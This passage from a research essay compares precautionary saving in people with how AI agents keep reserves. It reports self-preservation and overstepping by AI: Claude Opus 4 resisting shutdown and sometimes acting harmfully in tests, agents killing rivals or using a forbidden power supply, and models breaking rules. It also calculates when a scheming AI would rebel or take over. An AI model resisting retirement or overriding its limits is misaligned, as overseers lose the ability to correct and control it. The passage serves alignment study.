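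Another shortcut is to divide resources equally among the options. In the example with A and B, this gives the same answer as maxmin and requires no probabilities. But the agent still needs to know which options would fail together. Someone who splits their savings equally between two banks is poorly hedged if both banks have lent most of their money to the same property developer.

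## Insurance and the need for reserves

An agent can also protect itself with a claim on someone else's resources. For example, a driver whose insurer will replace a stolen car doesn't need to keep enough savings to buy a new one.

In the two-year example, an agent with logarithmic utility earned 100 in the first year and either 50 or 150 in the second, and saved 11 because of the risk. Suppose that it can't borrow, and that the government helps it if it earns only 50 in the second year. The table compares two kinds of help, each of which gives 5 to an agent that has saved nothing.

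| Help after a bad year | Saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| A grant of 5, however much the agent has saved | 9 |
| A top-up to 55 for anyone who has less than that | 0 |

The grant lowers saving because it makes the worst outcome less bad. The top-up does too, but it is also means-tested, so it shrinks by one unit for every unit the agent has saved. An agent that saved 11 would have 61 after a bad year and get no help, while one that saved nothing would be topped up to 55 and would have spent 11 more the year before. An agent with twice the income in both years would ignore the top-up and save 22, because it would never have less than 100, which is too much to qualify.

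### Evidence from welfare, unemployment benefits and health insurance

In 1990, Milwaukee County charged Grace Capetillo, a single mother on welfare, with fraud because she had more than $1,000 in her savings account. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes (1994), in *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance*, begin with this case and ask whether such rules explain why many poorer Americans have almost no savings. They simulated 16,000 households at each level of education, all with the same preferences and with uncertain earnings, medical bills and lifespans. The table gives the share of households in their fifties whose wealth was less than a year's income, under two levels of yearly consumption that the government might guarantee. The higher level is roughly what American programmes provided in 1984.

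| Education | $1,000 guaranteed | $7,000 guaranteed | Actual share in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 1.6% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| College degree | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

Small reserves may therefore reflect a safety net rather than impatience or inattention. But the model fits less well higher in the wealth distribution. Among households in their fifties without a diploma, it predicts wealth of $147,000 at the 60th percentile, but the actual figure was $59,000.

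Differences between government programmes provide more direct evidence. Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, compared American workers whose states would replace different shares of their wages if they lost their jobs. They estimated that halving this share would raise the average worker's financial assets by 14 per cent, or $241. The effect was stronger for workers at higher risk of unemployment. Arslan, Degerli and Kabaş (2025), in *Unintended consequences of unemployment insurance benefits*, compared places on either side of state borders and found that more generous benefits reduced bank deposits, probably because households saved less as a precaution.

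If an agent holds a larger reserve because it forecasts badly, insurance should reduce that reserve by more. In the two-year example, full insurance would lower saving by 23 for an agent that overestimates the risk by half, by 3 for one that perceives only half the risk, and not at all for one that overlooks it.

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, expanded between 1984 and 1993 to cover many more children and pregnant women. States expanded it at different times and for children of different ages. In *Public Health Insurance and Private Savings*, Gruber and Yelowitz (1999) use these differences to compare otherwise similar families. They estimate that by 1993 Medicaid had lowered the wealth of eligible households by 16.3 per cent and raised their spending by 4.2 per cent. These households owned so little that total wealth in the sample fell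 by only 1.3 per cent.

Some states refused Medicaid to families with more than a small amount of savings. In those states, each additional $1,000 of medical spending that Medicaid would cover reduced a family's wealth by 4.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in other states. The means test therefore mattered more than the insurance, as it does in the two-year example.

Later evidence is less clear. *Medicaid and Household Savings Behavior* (Gallagher, Gopalan and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers got different results from Gruber and Yelowitz when they changed the data or the method. The 2019 study covers 57,000 low-income taxpayers around the time of a further Medicaid expansion in 2014. On average, Medicaid eligibility had no significant effect on how much of their tax refund people planned to save. Among the third of households in the most financial difficulty, it raised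 planned saving by about 5 per cent of the refund, or $102. Some households without such difficulties, including those with a college degree, planned to save less when eligible.

Gallagher and colleagues argue that bankruptcy explains the increase. A household with heavy debts and no health insurance can escape a large medical bill by going bankrupt, so it has little reason to build up savings it might lose. Once Medicaid pays the bill, saving becomes worthwhile. In *Effects of the Medicaid expansion on low-income, childless household savings*, Lee (2019) also found that the poorest childless households earned more from savings after the expansion, which removed the means test on their assets. Insurance can therefore increase saving if it protects what an agent has already saved.

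### What a guarantee would insure for an AI system

AI developers regularly retire and replace old models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has offered a limited form of insurance against this. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer that still has them can run the model again. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses extensively internally from then on.

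One of Anthropic's reasons is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them, though it has not promised to act on the preferences they express.

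The company has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users. It also gave the model a place to publish essays after the model asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that the company is not committing to do the same for every model.

Guarantees like these differ in what they would protect, as the table shows.

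| Guarantee | What it would insure | What it would leave uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The possibility of running again | Activity, resources and progress towards the model's goals |
| Continued access for users | Some activity | Control over what the model does |
| Money the AI can spend | Resources | Its continued existence |
| A fund that serves the AI's goals | Some progress towards those goals, even after its retirement | Its own activity |

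If a model's goal is to cure a disease, storing its weights does little to help, but a successor that also works on the cure could achieve the goal without it. If a model cares about its own survival, such a successor does little to help, but stored weights make retirement reversible. Storage therefore helps most when a model values the chance of running again. It does not protect a model from being replaced by a successor with different values, which was part of what Claude Opus 4 objected to in the tests.

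### Deals with AI systems

Several researchers propose paying AI systems to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that secretly has goals its developers did not intend but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining much control over the future. The AI can also expect to be replaced soon by a more capable model, probably with different goals. Developers could offer to put money into a foundation whose trustees would further the AI's interests, as long as this did no harm. In return, the AI would reveal its goals, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security weaknesses. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

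Such an offer would require the fewest resources if the AI is easily satisfied. Redwood Research's examples are an AI that cares about its own well-being and one that wants some paperclips but does not care much how many. Even an AI that always wants more might accept, because it would probably get nothing otherwise.

A payment of this kind is more than insurance, because the AI loses it if it rebels. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by another research organisation, shows why this matters most for an AI that dislikes risk. It proposes training AI systems to act roughly as if they had the utility function

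*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world. If it fails, it gets nothing, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If it cooperates, it estimates a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised. An offer of $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, or about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. If the AI valued every dollar equally, the offer would have to be more than half of everything it could gain by taking over. With an α of 0.000001, the offer would have to be $3.94 million, which could still be affordable if the AI's work were valuable enough.

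Training an AI to have these preferences would also make it prudent. Kimball's measure of prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, equals α at every level of wealth, so the AI's precautionary saving does not fall as it gets richer. With α = 0.01, it would save 6 in the two-year example and would still save 6 if it earned 1,000 more each year. The same increase would cut the logarithmic agent's saving from 11 to about 1. An AI that is less tempted to take over the world could therefore have a more persistent reason to hold a reserve. A dependable wage would weaken that reason by making its income more certain.

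Forethought accepts that it might be safer to build AI systems that don't care about resources at all. But it argues that instrumental convergence and training both lead AI systems to want resources, so developers may find it easier to shape this desire than to remove it. It is uncertain whether they can shape it reliably, because they can train an AI on small gambles but not on real opportunities to take over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to avoid risk when the stakes were low. According to Forethought, much of this caution, though not all of it, carried over to choices with astronomical stakes.

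### Whether an AI would believe the promise

Insurance reduces the need for a reserve only if the agent expects the insurer to pay. In Forethought's example, no offer will persuade the AI to cooperate if it thinks the chance of payment is only 49 per cent. Even an unlimited payment would then be worth 0.49 to it, compared with 0.5 for rebelling.

An AI has good reasons to doubt what people tell it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that developers routinely lie to AI systems in tests and control much of what those systems see. An AI that forecasts badly may also have only a vague idea of how likely people are to keep a promise. If it thinks the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent and plans for the worst, it will treat the chance as 30 per cent. But it may be just as unsure whether a rebellion would succeed.

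One remedy is for companies to say publicly when they will be honest with AI systems, and then make many small payments on time. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that a company could instead sign contracts with people the AI trusts. Courts already enforce contracts between people and companies, so the AI would not need legal rights. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, because these would require less trust in what people will do years later. None of this helps if an AI is almost certain it could take over. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help people align the stronger ones.

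An AI also has to want what people offer. Transformer's news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says it is unclear whether AI systems want anything, or which entity a deal would be with, since many copies of a model can run at once. Forethought proposes solving the second problem by paying every copy, which would be affordable at ten cents a day.

### Insurance and risk-taking

Insurance can lead an agent to take more risks. Suppose the logarithmic agent has 60 and can take a gamble that leaves it with either 40 or 80, with equal probability. Without insurance it should refuse. If the government would top it up to 55 after a loss, it should accept, because the government would cover 15 of the 20 lost.

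A guarantee that still applies after a failed rebellion has the same effect. With α = 0.01, a certain $100 is worth 0.63 to Forethought's AI, so it prefers the $100 to a rebellion worth 0.5. But if it could keep the $100 after failing, rebelling would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.82, and it would rebel. A payment meant to prevent rebellion therefore has to depend on the AI's behaviour, but Anthropic's promise to store weights makes no exception for models that misbehave.

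Unconditional guarantees still reduce what an AI gains by rebelling, which is the best argument for them. In this example, rebelling is worth 0.5 more than cooperating without any payment, but only 0.18 more with $100 guaranteed in every case. That reduction could be enough to stop an AI that also dislikes deceiving or harming people, though an AI that cares only about its payoff would still rebel. Claude Opus 4's preference for ethical means in Anthropic's tests suggests that some models may be closer to the kind that could be stopped.

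Paying AIs to confess could also create a bad incentive: a commenter in the forum discussion *Risk-averse AIs* warned that an AI might claim to have bad goals just to collect the reward. The reply was that developers could pay first, let the AI spend the money as it likes, and learn about its goals from what it buys.

### Resources that an agent wants to use

Insurance replaces only the resources an agent holds in case something goes wrong. Suppose an AI that searches for new drugs uses 90 computers for experiments and keeps ten idle in case some fail. If a cloud company guarantees replacements, the AI no longer needs the ten spares, but it still needs the other 90. It may also use the spares for more experiments, much as families spent more once they had Medicaid.

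Proposals for risk-averse AI systems partly answer this objection, because they would also limit how much an AI gains from using more resources. With α = 0.01, an AI that has $1,000 is already within 0.005 per cent of the highest utility it could reach, but it would still prefer more money if it could get it safely. Forethought warns that an AI with too much risk aversion might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of working for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Such an AI would be unlikely to risk a takeover, but it could be quite willing to take small, unguarded amounts.

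## What tests of language-model agents show about saving and keeping options open

Language-model agents choose their actions with a system like the one behind ChatGPT. They misjudge what will happen, lose track of long tasks and make careless mistakes, which are among the limits that the four-premise argument is about. Researchers have given them businesses to run, energy to ration and gambles to choose between. But the evidence is thin, because very few of these experiments measured how much the agent kept in reserve, and they usually varied either the agent's surroundings or its abilities, not both.

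### When income or stock becomes harder to predict

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on saving and investing. They then simulated people who followed the advice of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, every year of their lives. When a request mentioned the economy, usually because the person was worried about inflation or a recession, the model advised saving about 4 percentage points more of the person's income.

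The model was responding to a client's worry, not to its own forecasting errors, though this looks like precaution. The savings also did little to protect the simulated people. When they lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model advised them to cut their spending by a similar proportion even though they had plenty saved. A perfect planner would hardly have cut spending at all.

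A perfect planner would save as much as the model advised only with a discount factor β of 1.034, which means caring more about next year than about this one. A more structured request that mentioned lifetime planning lowered this to 0.99. Simply giving the model all the facts about the client's finances made little difference, so missing information doesn't seem to explain the high saving. Rules of thumb may partly explain it, since 31 per cent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent.

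A language model can also write a rule that orders more stock when uncertainty is greater. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes one that subtracts a safety margin from the stock a business expects to have when its next delivery arrives. The margin grows with the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose the business wants 100 units, expects to have 60, and uses a margin of half the standard deviation. It orders 45 units if the standard deviation is 10, and 50 if it is 20. The model included the adjustment for uncertainty in the rule, but its size and direction came from simulations, which led to a safety margin in every setting.

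### Whether weaker agents hold more

The result closest to the claim about limited agents comes from the video game Doom, in which a player can fight, collect items, open doors or leave. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested small, fast models on 600 decisions from the game. When they chose wrongly, most of the models chose to collect an item 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as they would have by picking a wrong answer at random.

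Qwen3.6, a larger model, had a ratio of 1.8 when it answered immediately and 1.4 when it reasoned first. On Bailo's figures, it wrongly collected something in about 41 per cent of all decisions without reasoning and about 21 per cent with it. Gemma 4's ratio hardly changed, but that model failed to answer a third of the questions within the limit on reasoning.

In at least one model, less reasoning went with more collecting. But the experiment did not vary how predictable the game was, so it cannot show that the models collected items as a precaution. Smaller models did not collect more, either. Among three versions of a model called Kev, the smallest had the weakest tendency to over-collect. A fixed habit of collecting items would explain these results as well as precaution would, and one model that had trained on the game did not have this habit.

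In a simulated company, the more successful managers held more money in reserve. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a lender's finances for 132 months. The company started with $15 million and failed if it ran out of cash. Each month, the manager could try to raise money, bring the accounts up to date or do nothing. Only 16 per cent of the models' runs lasted to the end. The table compares some of the models with two experienced finance professionals.

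| Manager | Runs that survived | Average peak cash |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | $181 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $100 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $78 million |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | $54 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $52 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $39 million |

The professionals built up their cash in the first 20 months, well before conditions worsened. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of the months before its money ran out. In this test, therefore, poor planning led to smaller reserves. Bigger models did not always plan better, since Qwen3.5-9B did much better than Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 44 times its size.

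Not all of the cash was precautionary. The final score included the company's remaining cash, so managers had a reason to accumulate it even without any risk. Raising money also takes skill, and companies that failed early had less time to raise it.

An agent can also stockpile by mistake. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. In the most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept accumulating goods in its storeroom because it ordered new ones when the machine ran low instead of using those it already had. A cognitive limit increased the model's stock, even though the model wasn't building a reserve against a shortage.

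Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting money, daily fee and memory of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, but not how unpredictable its sales were. Without a daily fee, it sold no more than it did with one and often just waited for the next day. These models date from 2024, but newer ones can still manage stock badly. In *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on a network of vending machines, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based stock policy.

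In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied five small models that use up energy whenever they think and shut down when they have none left. The models earn energy by answering questions correctly, with hard questions earning four times as much as easy ones. Wrong answers earn nothing. The table shows how often the agents chose hard questions when each was trying to maximise its own energy.

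| Version of the experiment | Share of attempts at hard questions |
|---|---|
| Standard | 38% |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 57% |
| No discussion between agents | 20% |
| Half as many questions to choose from | 33% |

The agents took more risks without memory, probably because they could not learn from their failures. When they could not discuss, they took fewer risks, although they also had more energy to spare. So depriving agents of information can make them bolder or more cautious. Having fewer questions made them slightly more cautious, except when their goal was to maximise the group's energy.

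To hold the right reserve, an agent has to predict how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, at each step of a task, the most and the least they might still have to spend. Stronger agents were not reliably better at this. The correlation between ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35, so a more able AI agent is not necessarily a more sophisticated one.

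### Seeking information and using options

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose a series of experiments to run. Their written reasoning expressed an intention to explore, but they tended to choose experiments whose results they were already fairly sure of, and letting them reason strengthened this tendency. Their choices matched their intentions better when they had a tool that estimated their uncertainty. This supports the point that agents need sophistication, or a substitute for it, to act on the value of learning.

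More options may also be of limited use to these agents. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as a list of options grew, models increasingly favoured those near the beginning, regardless of where the right answer was. They therefore choose less well from longer lists, and when that happens, extra options can leave an agent worse off.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This influence correlated strongly with success in text games and web tasks, but the correlation doesn't show whether the more successful agents sought influence.

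### What prompts and human writing contribute

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a simulated world where they die if they run out of energy. In one experiment, two agents had little energy, and each could get more only by killing the other and taking its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to its instructions, the figure fell to 17 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked half the time under both versions of the instructions, and GPT-4.1 never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per version.

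Masumori and Ikegami did not tell the agents to survive. They think the models learned to value survival from human writing, where survival is a very common theme. But they did tell each agent that it could attack others "to get their energy", which may have suggested the idea. *The Energy Society* went further by telling its agents that survival was their main motivation.

Agents with identical instructions can hold very different reserves. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, copies of GPT-4o mini lived where energy was plentiful and could use 150 units of it to reproduce. Most did so almost as soon as they had enough, but a substantial minority built up much more first.

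Agents may also take resources to get ahead of others. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes agents that share a battery and can draw on a forbidden power supply. One agent decided to use the forbidden supply on its first turn, when it had plenty of power, to "secure a power advantage early in the game". When power was scarce, three of the four agents turned to the forbidden supply as soon as the shared battery was empty. The first agent's reasoning was competitive, and the others were responding to a shortage that had already happened, so none of them was saving because the future is hard to predict.

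In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models almost always preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a bet on an urn with unknown contents, whereas people are much less consistent. The models may dislike ambiguity, or they may be repeating the usual answer to a common textbook problem.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, found that both models they tested were more risk-averse than people. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical and financial decisions. Most models that were relatively cautious in one area were also relatively cautious in the others, so their attitudes probably don't just reflect how a single question was worded. But neither risk aversion nor a dislike of ambiguity is enough to make an agent save more.

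### Taking resources to finish a task

An agent that breaks a rule to get a resource may do so only to finish its current task. For example, it might use a password without permission because it can't complete a report otherwise. Copying the password in case it is useful later would be closer to building a reserve.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten models on realistic computer tasks in which they could take shortcuts that broke their instructions, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. The researchers varied how useful the shortcut was and whether the permitted route was blocked. Across 1,680 runs, the models broke the rules relatively rarely, and when they did, they were not necessarily following a plan against people's interests. These violations are weak evidence of stockpiling because the shortcuts helped with the task itself.

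*SysAdmin* (2026) used language models to judge whether agents were seeking power, with one judge looking only for resource acquisition. At first, the judges tended to classify merely excessive actions as power-seeking, so the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions.

Agents can also use more resources without saving any. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models worked on 72 tasks that they could solve with cheap information. All three spent more when they had a larger budget. A budget limit might help such an agent, but its spending doesn't show a tendency to keep a reserve.

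### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the risk and the agent's abilities separately. Researchers could turn the earlier two-year saving example into a two-round game. Second-round income would be either a certain 100 or an equal chance of 50 or 150. In each round, the agent would score the logarithm of what it spends, and money left at the end would earn nothing. Some agents would receive a perfect forecast of their second-round income before deciding how much to save, much as some of the starlings received a warning before each food shortage. The table shows how much three kinds of agent would save on average.

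| Agent | Income certain | Income risky, with forecast | Income risky, no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves as a precaution | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Always saves 11 out of habit | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Expects 100 unless told otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent in the first row saves more because it cannot foresee its income. Researchers could then test other limits one at a time, by shortening the agent's memory, restricting its reasoning or replacing one in ten of its actions with a random one. They could also tell half of the agents how large their errors usually are, to test whether this knowledge of their own limits (sophistication) matters.

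Models differ in many ways besides ability, so it would be better to compare versions of one model saved at different points in its training, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does with the open model OLMo-3. Researchers should also measure each agent's forecasting skill separately, because a model that saves too little may be able to forecast but fail to use its forecasts. Similarly, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one.

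To measure delay, the researchers could offer the agent the earlier project, which costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, and reduce any payoff from waiting by a fifth. The agent should then wait only if it will learn the result before investing. They could also sell the agent two assets that pay out in opposite circumstances, then measure how much it accumulates by the total it buys and how well it hedges by the balance between the two.

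An agent may try something to learn about it or because it could open up further options, so exploration needs two measures. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) uses both in a game where players combine elements to make new ones. One measure is how far an element expands what the player can do. The other is the element's novelty, calculated as √(log *T*/(*t* + 1)), where *T* is the number of turns so far and *t* is how often the player has used the element. After 100 turns, an unused element has a novelty score of 2.1 and one used 20 times scores 0.5.

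Researchers should leave survival out of the instructions and repeat the experiment with different wordings. They could also use invented currencies, as *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) does, so that agents can't rely on familiar examples. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which covers 54 models, reverses the order of the two options in half of its lottery trials.

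The experiment would also need many more runs than most of these studies had. Backlund and Petersson, for example, ran each model five times. If an agent's saving typically varied by 30 from one run to the next, researchers would need about 120 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 11.
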